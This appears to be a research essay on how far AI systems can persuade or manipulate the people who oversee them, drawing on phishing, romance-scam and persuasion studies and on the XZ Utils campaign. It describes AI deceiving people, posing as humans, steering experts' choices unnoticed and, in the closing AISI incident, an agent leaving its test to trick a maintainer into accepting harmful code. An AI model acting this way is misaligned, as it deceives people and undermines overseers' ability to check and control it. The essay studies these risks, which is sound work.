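Researchers have begun to test AI systems as attackers. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues had an AI research roughly 100 volunteers and write each of them a personal phishing email. The AI's emails got 54 percent of their targets to click, the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for a generic email. In 2025 Heiding and Simon Lermen tried AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, and 11 percent fell for them. The gap between 54 and 11 percent also suggests that results depend heavily on the email and the audience, whether a human or an AI does the writing. Researchers have studied voice calls less. A group led by João Figueiredo reported in 2024 that many of the 240 participants who spoke to its automated caller gave away sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls.

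A single email or call gives the attacker little time, but in a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance with someone by text before steering the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust, mostly by following scripts. They dropped anyone who seemed too poor or too wary. Once a target trusted them, they had to hand the target over to a senior specialist, who asked for the money.

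Gressel and colleagues then compared an AI with human operators at the trust-building stage. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat by text with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One partner was an AI instructed to deny being one. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. Both followed the same general plan and kept the friendship platonic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

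Of the 22 volunteers who finished, ten (46 percent) installed the AI's app and four (18 percent) installed the human's. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it between 70 and 80 percent of all their messages. One called its companionship "almost addictive". Some had moments of doubt, usually because their partner knew so much. One asked their partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. Twenty of the 22 correctly identified the AI, but only after the researchers had told them that one partner was an AI.

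A difference of six people is weak evidence. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some volunteers may have preferred the tool. The human operators were staff doing the chats as part of their regular jobs, not real scammers, whereas the AI could be attentive all day and restart the conversation whenever it lapsed. Installing an app is a small request, and the volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners, so nobody could drop out early as most real targets do.

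Still, some of what helped the AI in this trial would also be present in a workplace. An overseer who uses an AI system every day spends far more than 15 minutes with it, and it always answers promptly and pleasantly. Unlike the volunteers, she knows that it is an AI, unless it contacts her under a human colleague's name. Automated monitoring might also miss the manipulation. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them, because a friendly chat looks harmless until the request arrives. Gausen also reports that AI systems beat humans at deception in experiments at the AI Security Institute.

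Scam operations still don't trust AI to ask the victim for money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this last step takes improvisation and a close reading of the victim's mood, and that managers would not risk weeks of work by automating it. The trial tested only a mild request on the seventh day, so it does not show whether the insiders are right.

### XZ Utils

The most patient publicly known campaign against a software overseer used ordinary emails and accounts that seemed to belong to people. Its target was Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer who maintained XZ Utils without pay in his spare time. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers. Collin decided which changes went into the program, so a great many machines depended on his judgement.

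In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan started sending Collin small, useful improvements. The following spring, other accounts with little or no history elsewhere began complaining on the project's public mailing list that Collin was too slow and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. He added that the project was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add changes directly and publish new versions. In February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden way into the computers that ran it.

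Many people who have since read the exchange suspect that the complainers and Jia Tan belonged to the same operation. If so, some accounts applied pressure while another offered relief, much as the prisoner's cellmates in Peking did both at different times. Unlike the prisoners, Collin could walk away, but he was ill and had nobody to share the work with, and strangers were criticising him in public. The one person offering to help had done good work for months. Nobody asked Collin to break a rule, since such projects normally survive by handing responsibility to capable volunteers.

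Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, uncovered the plot by accident. While measuring the speed of some database software, he noticed that remote logins to his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He might not have investigated if the hidden code had been a little faster. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release. By then the altered version had reached mostly test editions of Linux, not the stable ones that businesses run.

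We cannot infer from one success how often such campaigns work, because failed ones seldom become public. In April 2024, however, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, disclosed a similar attempt. It had received a series of emails under different names, in which the senders asked to become maintainers of a popular project so that they could fix urgent problems, which they did not describe. The foundation gave none of them access. The emails had gone to a council that looks after many projects, so no volunteer had to deal with them alone.

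## How far AI changes minds in experiments

Persuasion experiments last longer than phishing tests, which record what someone does in a few seconds. An AI argues with a person for several minutes, and researchers then measure how far the person's opinion has moved. Unlike the historical cases, the experiments also assign participants at random, so they can show how much of the change the persuader caused.

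### What a five-point shift means

In the usual design, a participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanges text messages with an AI that argues for one side, and then rates the statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to talk to an AI about something unrelated. They measure the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see whether the change has lasted.

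An average shift of five points can mean that everyone moved slightly, or that ten people in a hundred moved 50 points and the other 90 did not move. If a hundred people start evenly spread along the scale and each moves five points toward agreement, only about five cross the midpoint. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

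An overseer usually decides yes or no, so the effect of a small shift in her confidence depends on how close she already was to approving. Suppose a reviewer approves any change that she is at least 90 percent sure is safe. A five-point rise in her confidence would lead her to approve if she started at 87 percent, but not if she started at 30.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most conversations were about one of ten policy proposals for Britain, and a typical one lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

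The weakest human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers. Another 87 had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, instructed to persuade by providing information.

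| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are relative to a chat about a non-political topic. The AI moved people by about 13 points on the same measure, while the most persuasive person, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

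Forty-three of the debaters came back for the coaching and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterward they made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

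The debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world, disappeared.

### The volume of information

Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI usually wins because it gets more information into the conversation. The limits on length and speed cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted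 for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. For a given number of claims, AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The researchers changed length and speed together, and either could have mattered for reasons unrelated to the number of claims, such as giving people more time to think of objections. They also did not assign anyone to make a particular number of claims. Even if the number of claims does matter, there are several possible reasons. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader, or readers might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

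False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. An overseer can check claims against logs and documents, which the participants had little chance to do during a chat. But few people could check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and someone who checked only a few might end up overconfident.

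### Donations, and ten months later

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give money away. They hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI.

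In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real decisions to donate. People also give away a bonus they have just received more easily than money already in the bank. Still, the participants did give up money, which makes this better evidence about action than a change on a rating scale.

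In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the donation participants received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. Most of the change had faded, so very little of it would count as conversion.

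### Manipulative tactics

The models in that study mostly gave people information. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested what happens when a model also plays on people's feelings and biases. They gave two versions of Gemini 3 Pro the hidden goal of moving the participant toward one side. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They told the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the public policy conversations, at least one such tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of the first version's responses and 8.8 percent of the second's, so the model sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to.

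The extra manipulation made little difference. In each of public policy, finance and health, the researchers measured whether people strengthened an existing belief, reversed it, made a commitment in principle, or committed money. They report that the manipulative version did better than the other on two of these twelve outcomes, namely strengthening beliefs about finance and reversing beliefs about health. In public policy, both versions did better than static information cards on most measures, but neither did better than the other.

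Some of the tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move toward the AI's side when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or encouraged people to distrust their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the AI may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Even the manipulative version used none of the tactics in about 70 percent of its responses, so participants in both groups were probably reading similar arguments much of the time. If information accounts for most of an AI's persuasive effect, as Hackenburg and colleagues think, an overseer who watches only for emotional pressure could miss most of what is influencing her.

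The results also varied with the subject and the country. The AI had the most influence in finance and the least in health, where the information cards were unusually persuasive and participants found the model repetitive. Results from India differed from those from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to an action, yet less likely to have strengthened their beliefs. Here again, the effects on actions and beliefs differed, which is a reason to be careful about using any of these groups to predict how safety testers would behave.

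### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having the facts on its side gives a persuader an advantage. In the experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. An AI then argued for or against each participant's theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to make up evidence.

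On average, arguing for the truth gave the AI no advantage. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. The ordinary version, with its safeguards in place, did about the same. Participants rated the AI as more informative and less adversarial when it was misleading them, perhaps because it was encouraging a suspicion they already had.

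Some people changed their minds far more than the average. The unsafeguarded model moved 7 percent of the people it misled by at least 40 points, compared with 16 percent of those it talked out of a theory. That 7 percent matters more than the average when one overseer's mistake is enough to cause harm.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse soon afterwards. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation with the AI, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation, in which another AI rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to slightly below its starting level. But participants had just read that the AI might have lied to them, and the correcting AI had the full transcript of the first conversation.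 An overseer would get similar help only if someone else realised that she had been misled, and by then her approval might already have taken effect.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting the theories to 4.6 points, while its success at debunking them stayed at about 11. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote a theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

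Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. Before and after talking to these four models, participants wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would post in favour of their theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by about nine points at most, even with models that had greatly changed private beliefs. An overseer who had to defend an approval to colleagues might be similarly hesitant, although posting about a conspiracy theory probably risks more embarrassment than a routine approval.

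### People with firm views

Costello and colleagues accepted only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, so nobody in these experiments was firmly for or against the theory under discussion. The best-known evidence on firmer beliefs is an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which GPT-4 tried to talk believers out of conspiracy theories. According to Linch, the conversations reduced belief by 20 percent, and the reduction was still there two months later. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, note that many people had assumed such beliefs were practically immune to evidence.

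That result shows that an AI can shift the beliefs of people who have made up their minds, and for longer than a day. But a 20 percent reduction would only take someone from 80 to 64, which is still on the believing side. GPT-4 was also arguing for the better-supported view, whereas an AI seeking an improper approval would often have to argue for the weaker one.

More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. However, someone can oppose a policy in a survey without caring much about it, and the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to win. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 points among those who began with fairly high agreement, partly because people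 who already agree have less room to move.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller with people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, but this doesn't tell us how far well-informed people moved. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Overseers are likely to be frequent users. Whether they also trust the system more than most people do probably depends on the job and on how long the system has gone without an obvious mistake.

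Overseers normally know that they are dealing with an AI, but this may not protect them. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI thought its opinions were fixed, so they argued back less and ended up more persuaded. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that its chatbots worked despite being perceived as AI. People may be warier when a question matters more to them, but the AI changed minds in both cases.

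The stakes in all these experiments were low. Participants could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds, and hardly any had a professional reason to refuse. An exception is the AI Security Institute's work on deception, where AI beat humans. Gausen says that 16,000 people played games that gave them an incentive not to reveal secret information if their partner was an AI. Their position was closer to an overseer's, but they had to work out whether they were talking to an AI, and a secret in a game is easier to give up than a real password.

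Even fewer studies examine long contact with an AI. In the institute's studies of AI companionship, Gausen found that people came to want more of it while enjoying it less. Such attachment might make an overseer reluctant to report or restrict a system, but the studies did not ask anyone to do either. Almost all the evidence comes from strangers who talked to a model for a few minutes, apart from research on professionals who check AI output, which is mainly about a different kind of failure.

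### Persuasion in ordinary use

AI may not have the same effects outside experiments, which recruit people and pay them to pay attention. Anthropic used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, from one week in December 2025, for cases in which Claude might seriously undermine a person's own judgement. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for "reality distortion", in which Claude confirms delusions or invents facts. About one in 6,000 had severe potential for "action distortion", in which people act against their own values, for example by sending a relative a harsh message that Claude wrote.

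*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the full paper on this research, also reports how often conversations showed signs that the distortion had actually happened. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations (about one in 2,100), and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent (about one in 5,600). Some people in these conversations told Claude that they regretted what they had sent, or that it hadn't sounded like them.

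We can't compare these rates with the experimental results, because nobody had told Claude to persuade anyone. Many of the conversations were about subjects such as programming, where the researchers found almost no potential for distortion. The rates are per conversation, so the share of users affected at some point could be considerably higher. The researchers saw only what people typed, so they could have missed harm that nobody mentioned.

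In these cases, Claude seldom pushed people toward anything. They asked it what to do, or whether they were in the right, and accepted the answer with little argument. At the time, they also tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. An overseer who asks an AI system whether its own work is safe, and is relieved to hear that it is, has given the system influence even though it didn't try to persuade them.

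### Where are the persuaded voters?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, the 2026 American midterm elections should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters said that only 1.7 percent replied and that 10 to 20 percent of those, or at most about one in 300 of the voters texted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Tadepalli adds that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations had reached many real people.

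The advertising figures are weak evidence about conversation, because people don't converse with an advertisement, even one made with AI. Many other things also affect elections, and they could easily have hidden a persuasive effect of a point or two. The chatbot figures are more relevant, and they support Tadepalli's explanation that people in experiments have already agreed to listen. In ordinary life, a persuader first has to get their attention.

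Simon reports that once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuasion by AI costs an estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This saving is useful but not revolutionary. Linch weighs the experiments against the apparent lack of real-world effects and concludes that current AI is probably between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping public opinion.

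The difficulty of getting voters' attention protects them from persuasion. Overseers have much less of this protection, since they have to read what the AI writes. A code reviewer has other advantages over the participants in an experiment, because she can take longer than 14 minutes, ask a colleague, and refuse without giving a reason. But in how easily the AI can get her attention, which Tadepalli and Simon consider decisive, she is more like those participants than like a voter.

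### Do the tests understate the models?

The experiments may also understate what the models can do. Linch points out that research lags behind the newest models, and that researchers face ethical limits that someone with bad intentions would ignore. Costello and colleagues, for instance, warned participants beforehand that some of the information might be inaccurate, which could have put them on their guard.

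Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions did so by up to 27 percent. The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The 2026 contest with the debaters used the most effective instructions from this study but publicly available models, so a model trained to persuade might have won by more.

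Linch's most striking example is a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Accounts run by GPT-4o reached about the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. The model invented identities to support its case, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated similar arguments by GPT-4o and by people, and the model did better than about 78 percent of the human writers.

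The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap does not prove that laboratory tests understate persuasion by that much. The forum's users had also invited people to change their minds, which makes them easier to persuade than most. But they did not know they were in a study, and the model could lie to them about who it was. An overseer's own AI system could not easily pose as a trauma counsellor, though it might write to her posing as a colleague.

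## When the person checking an AI's work is the target

Participants in persuasion experiments usually only have to talk, but an overseer also has to decide whether something an AI system has produced is right or safe, and the system may have more relevant knowledge than she does. Few studies or incidents involve people in that position. A case is most useful here if checking the AI was part of the person's real work, the AI was trying to get something the person should have refused, and giving way could have done real damage. Of the five cases below, only the last meets all three conditions.

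| Case | Person doing the checking | Was there something to refuse? | Were the consequences real? | Resemblance to an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box role-plays, from 2002 | Volunteer playing a guard | Yes, within the game | Only a bet | Low |
| Google's LaMDA, 2021–22 | Engineer testing a chatbot | No | Yes | Moderate |
| "Persuasion bombing" study | Management consultant | Yes, bad advice | No | Moderate |
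| Anthropic's study of experts | Data analyst | No, both options were sound | No | Moderate |
| Incident of July 2026 | Maintainer of public software | Yes, harmful code | Yes | High |

### Guarding a pretend AI

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued online with people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe inside a sealed computer. It could exchange text with a guard, but the guard would never let it out. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade the guard to release it. He had no such AI, so he offered to play one himself.

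The two players typed to each other for at least two hours. The guard could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. The player in the AI's role could not offer real money or favours, and tricking the guard into typing the release phrase did not count. Afterwards the players announced who had won and kept the conversation secret.

Yudkowsky won both games he played that year, for small stakes, against people who had doubted that anything he said would change their minds. Others then offered him thousands of dollars if he could beat them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He then stopped playing, and later wrote that he had not liked who he became when he started to lose.

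He won three of five games, which is startling because his opponents only had to keep saying no. But with so few games, the 95 percent confidence interval for his success rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent. Other people have since played with mixed results. One, writing as Tuxedage, reported in 2013 losing a first game and then winning two. Nobody has a full count, and players are more likely to announce a surprising win than a refusal.

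Because the conversations are secret, we can't tell why the guards gave in. They might have found an argument convincing, become tired or upset, or decided that an AI win would usefully warn the public. The guards had volunteered, often out of curiosity about what Yudkowsky could say, and they knew that opening the box would release nothing. An overseer has more reason to refuse and can usually end the conversation. Still, the games are some evidence that people who feel certain they would refuse can be wrong, as the nurses who expected to question a doctor's telephone order may have been.

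### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing whether LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, used hateful or discriminatory language. He also talked to it about religion and its rights, and it produced statements that it was afraid of being turned off. Lemoine concluded that LaMDA was sentient, which Google thought was plainly false.

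In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document making the case. The company looked into his claims and rejected them. He tried to get LaMDA a lawyer and spoke to a congressional committee's staff about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He told his story to the *Washington Post* that June, and Google dismissed him in July.

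Lemoine was converted, not just compliant. He made considerable sacrifices for his belief, and kept it after he had lost both his job and his access to LaMDA. Yet there is no sign that LaMDA was following a plan to convert him, and he supplied some of the ideas himself. In the transcript he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and LaMDA agreed. He said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. He was an ordained Christian mystic, so he may have been more ready than most engineers to believe that a machine had a soul.

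Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims as sweeping as Lemoine's. That would mean fewer than one percent of them made such claims, though Google had an interest in presenting him as an exception, and colleagues who half agreed with him had good reason to keep quiet. Such a low rate is reassuring if a company needs most of its testers to stay sceptical, but less so if any one of several hundred people can release a system, since Lemoine did break his employer's rules on LaMDA's behalf.

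### Consultants who pushed back

An overseer who doubts an AI's answer will probably first ask the AI about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of what happened when management consultants did this. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the model's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained.

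When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant pressed further, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances about the effort it had made, but the conclusion stayed the same. It answered further questions with a wider mixture of logic, claims to credibility and friendliness. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

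The extra statistics may matter more than the flattery. MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the research, *Validating LLM Output?*, warns that large volumes of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement. This fits with what Hackenburg and colleagues found, that AI persuaders seem to persuade mainly by getting more information into a conversation. A consultant who asks one question and receives a page of new figures has more to check.

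Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants instead of 72, and the website Skills4Good AI adds that they made 132 attempts to check the model's work. Most likely, 244 consultants used GPT-4 and only 72 of them challenged it, a little under twice each on average. If so, about 70 percent of the consultants never seriously questioned the AI. Their failure to question it may be a bigger problem for oversight than what happened to those who did.

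According to Skills4Good AI, GPT-4 argued its case more strongly after each of the 132 challenges. This uniform result may partly reflect how the researchers classified the replies, because a good analyst asked to justify a correct answer also gives more reasons. The behaviour is only a fault if the model defends its wrong answers about as hard as its right ones. Walsh reports that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but does not compare how hard it defended wrong and right answers.

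Walsh also gives no figure for how often the consultants gave in. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says only that a person may end up persuaded, or so worn down that they accept the output. An earlier paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), gives a rough idea of the damage. In that study, Boston Consulting Group staff also chose between a fictitious company's brands, in what appears to be the same exercise. About 84 percent of those working without AI chose correctly, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using GPT-4. Using the AI therefore seems to have lowered the share of correct answers by 14 to 24 percentage points, although this drop includes people who accepted its first answer without question.

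Nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade the consultants. It is several generations old, and newer models may concede mistakes more readily. But a model seeking an improper approval could presumably argue at least as hard as GPT-4 did. Its overseer would have the same difficulty as the consultants, who were trying to check an answer by questioning the system that had produced it.

### Analysts and a coin flip

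The consultants could at least see that GPT-4 was defending a position. In October 2026 Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, a study of influence that was much harder to notice. It begins with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. To test that assumption, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a statistical study with an agent's help and deliver a recommendation (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

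All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for working out what caused what, and 90 percent called themselves proficient or expert, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). But just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to a German article on the study, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

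They spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, about 40 percent of whom had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or close it. The service would be worth expanding if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but the board had not said how to measure productivity.

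The analysts therefore had to make several choices that had no single right answer. They could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. They could look at how farms changed after enrolling, or compare enrolled farms with the others and adjust for their differences. They also had to decide whether the estimate should cover all members or only the enrolled farms, and whether large farms should count for more than small ones. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

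For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and another did the same for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's side 86 percent of the time. That figure is a little misleading by itself, because a coin flip decided which side the agent took, so someone who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time. A better measure is that analysts picked an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Unless some analysts deliberately went against the agent, about seven choices in ten would have been different if the coin had landed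 the other way.

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion to change. In 77 percent of the decisions, the agent presented its side before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Going along with a competent assistant is not obviously a mistake when both options are reasonable and the analyst has no preference.

The behavior of analysts who did have a view is harder to explain. They switched sides 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. These figures probably rest on few decisions. If the agent went first in 77 percent of 200 decisions, an analyst can have gone first in at most 46, and the coin would have made the agent disagree in only about half of those. The difference is still too large to be plausibly due to chance, but 60 percent is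 a rough figure.

The coin flips had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend what the agent favoured, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the earlier choices had already shaped much of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or close the service using only the sides assigned to the agent on the four analytical choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. An overseer who is on guard only at the final approval could already have settled most of it in smaller decisions that looked technical.

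### Did the analysts notice?

None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its preferences. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their written justifications, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were just as confident as the rest.

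The analysts may have been aware of the influence even though they didn't mention it. People asked to justify a statistical method normally give statistical reasons, and few would write that a colleague had suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. In Kelman's terms, some may have internalised the argument while others only complied. A manager reading the justifications could not have told these groups apart, and could easily have taken 50 signed reports as 50 independent judgements. Turner (2026) worries in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on choices its author barely considered.

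Greater expertise did not reliably help. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI made no reliable difference. The study had 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it gives little support to the confidence of a senior neuroscientist in Requarth's *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (2026), who used AI feedback on her grant proposals and was not worried about its influence because her "mind is active".

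The study has some weaknesses as evidence about oversight. The researchers registered their plan for analysing the results only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts did one task, with invented data, in a field new to them. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task relatively low-stakes and fairly neutral in values, and suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them or the bias fits their own. A safety tester deciding whether to release a model would probably think harder than an analyst advising a fictional cooperative.

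More importantly, no option the agent argued for was wrong, so 86 percent is not the rate at which experts would approve something dangerous. The agent's instructions also made it give way to clear contrary evidence, whereas a system seeking an improper approval might hide that evidence. The study measures how much an AI influences decisions that an expert could defend either way. Overseers make many such decisions, such as whether a strange test result is serious enough to investigate.

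An AI can have a preference even without hidden instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without any, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If several teams use the same model, they could all reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned this could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

Avoiding the agent would have had drawbacks too. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI, and six of their analyses (55 percent) had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6 percent of the analyses done with AI. They also took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The group was small, and some of the gap may reflect who chose to work without AI. But an employer who made overseers work without AI to protect their judgement might well end up with more mistakes.

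### The maintainer who refused

The case closest to real oversight happened by accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent went outside the test and tried to get harmful code into a real, publicly used software project. The project's maintainer had to approve the code, and the agent tried unsuccessfully to deceive the maintainer into approving it.

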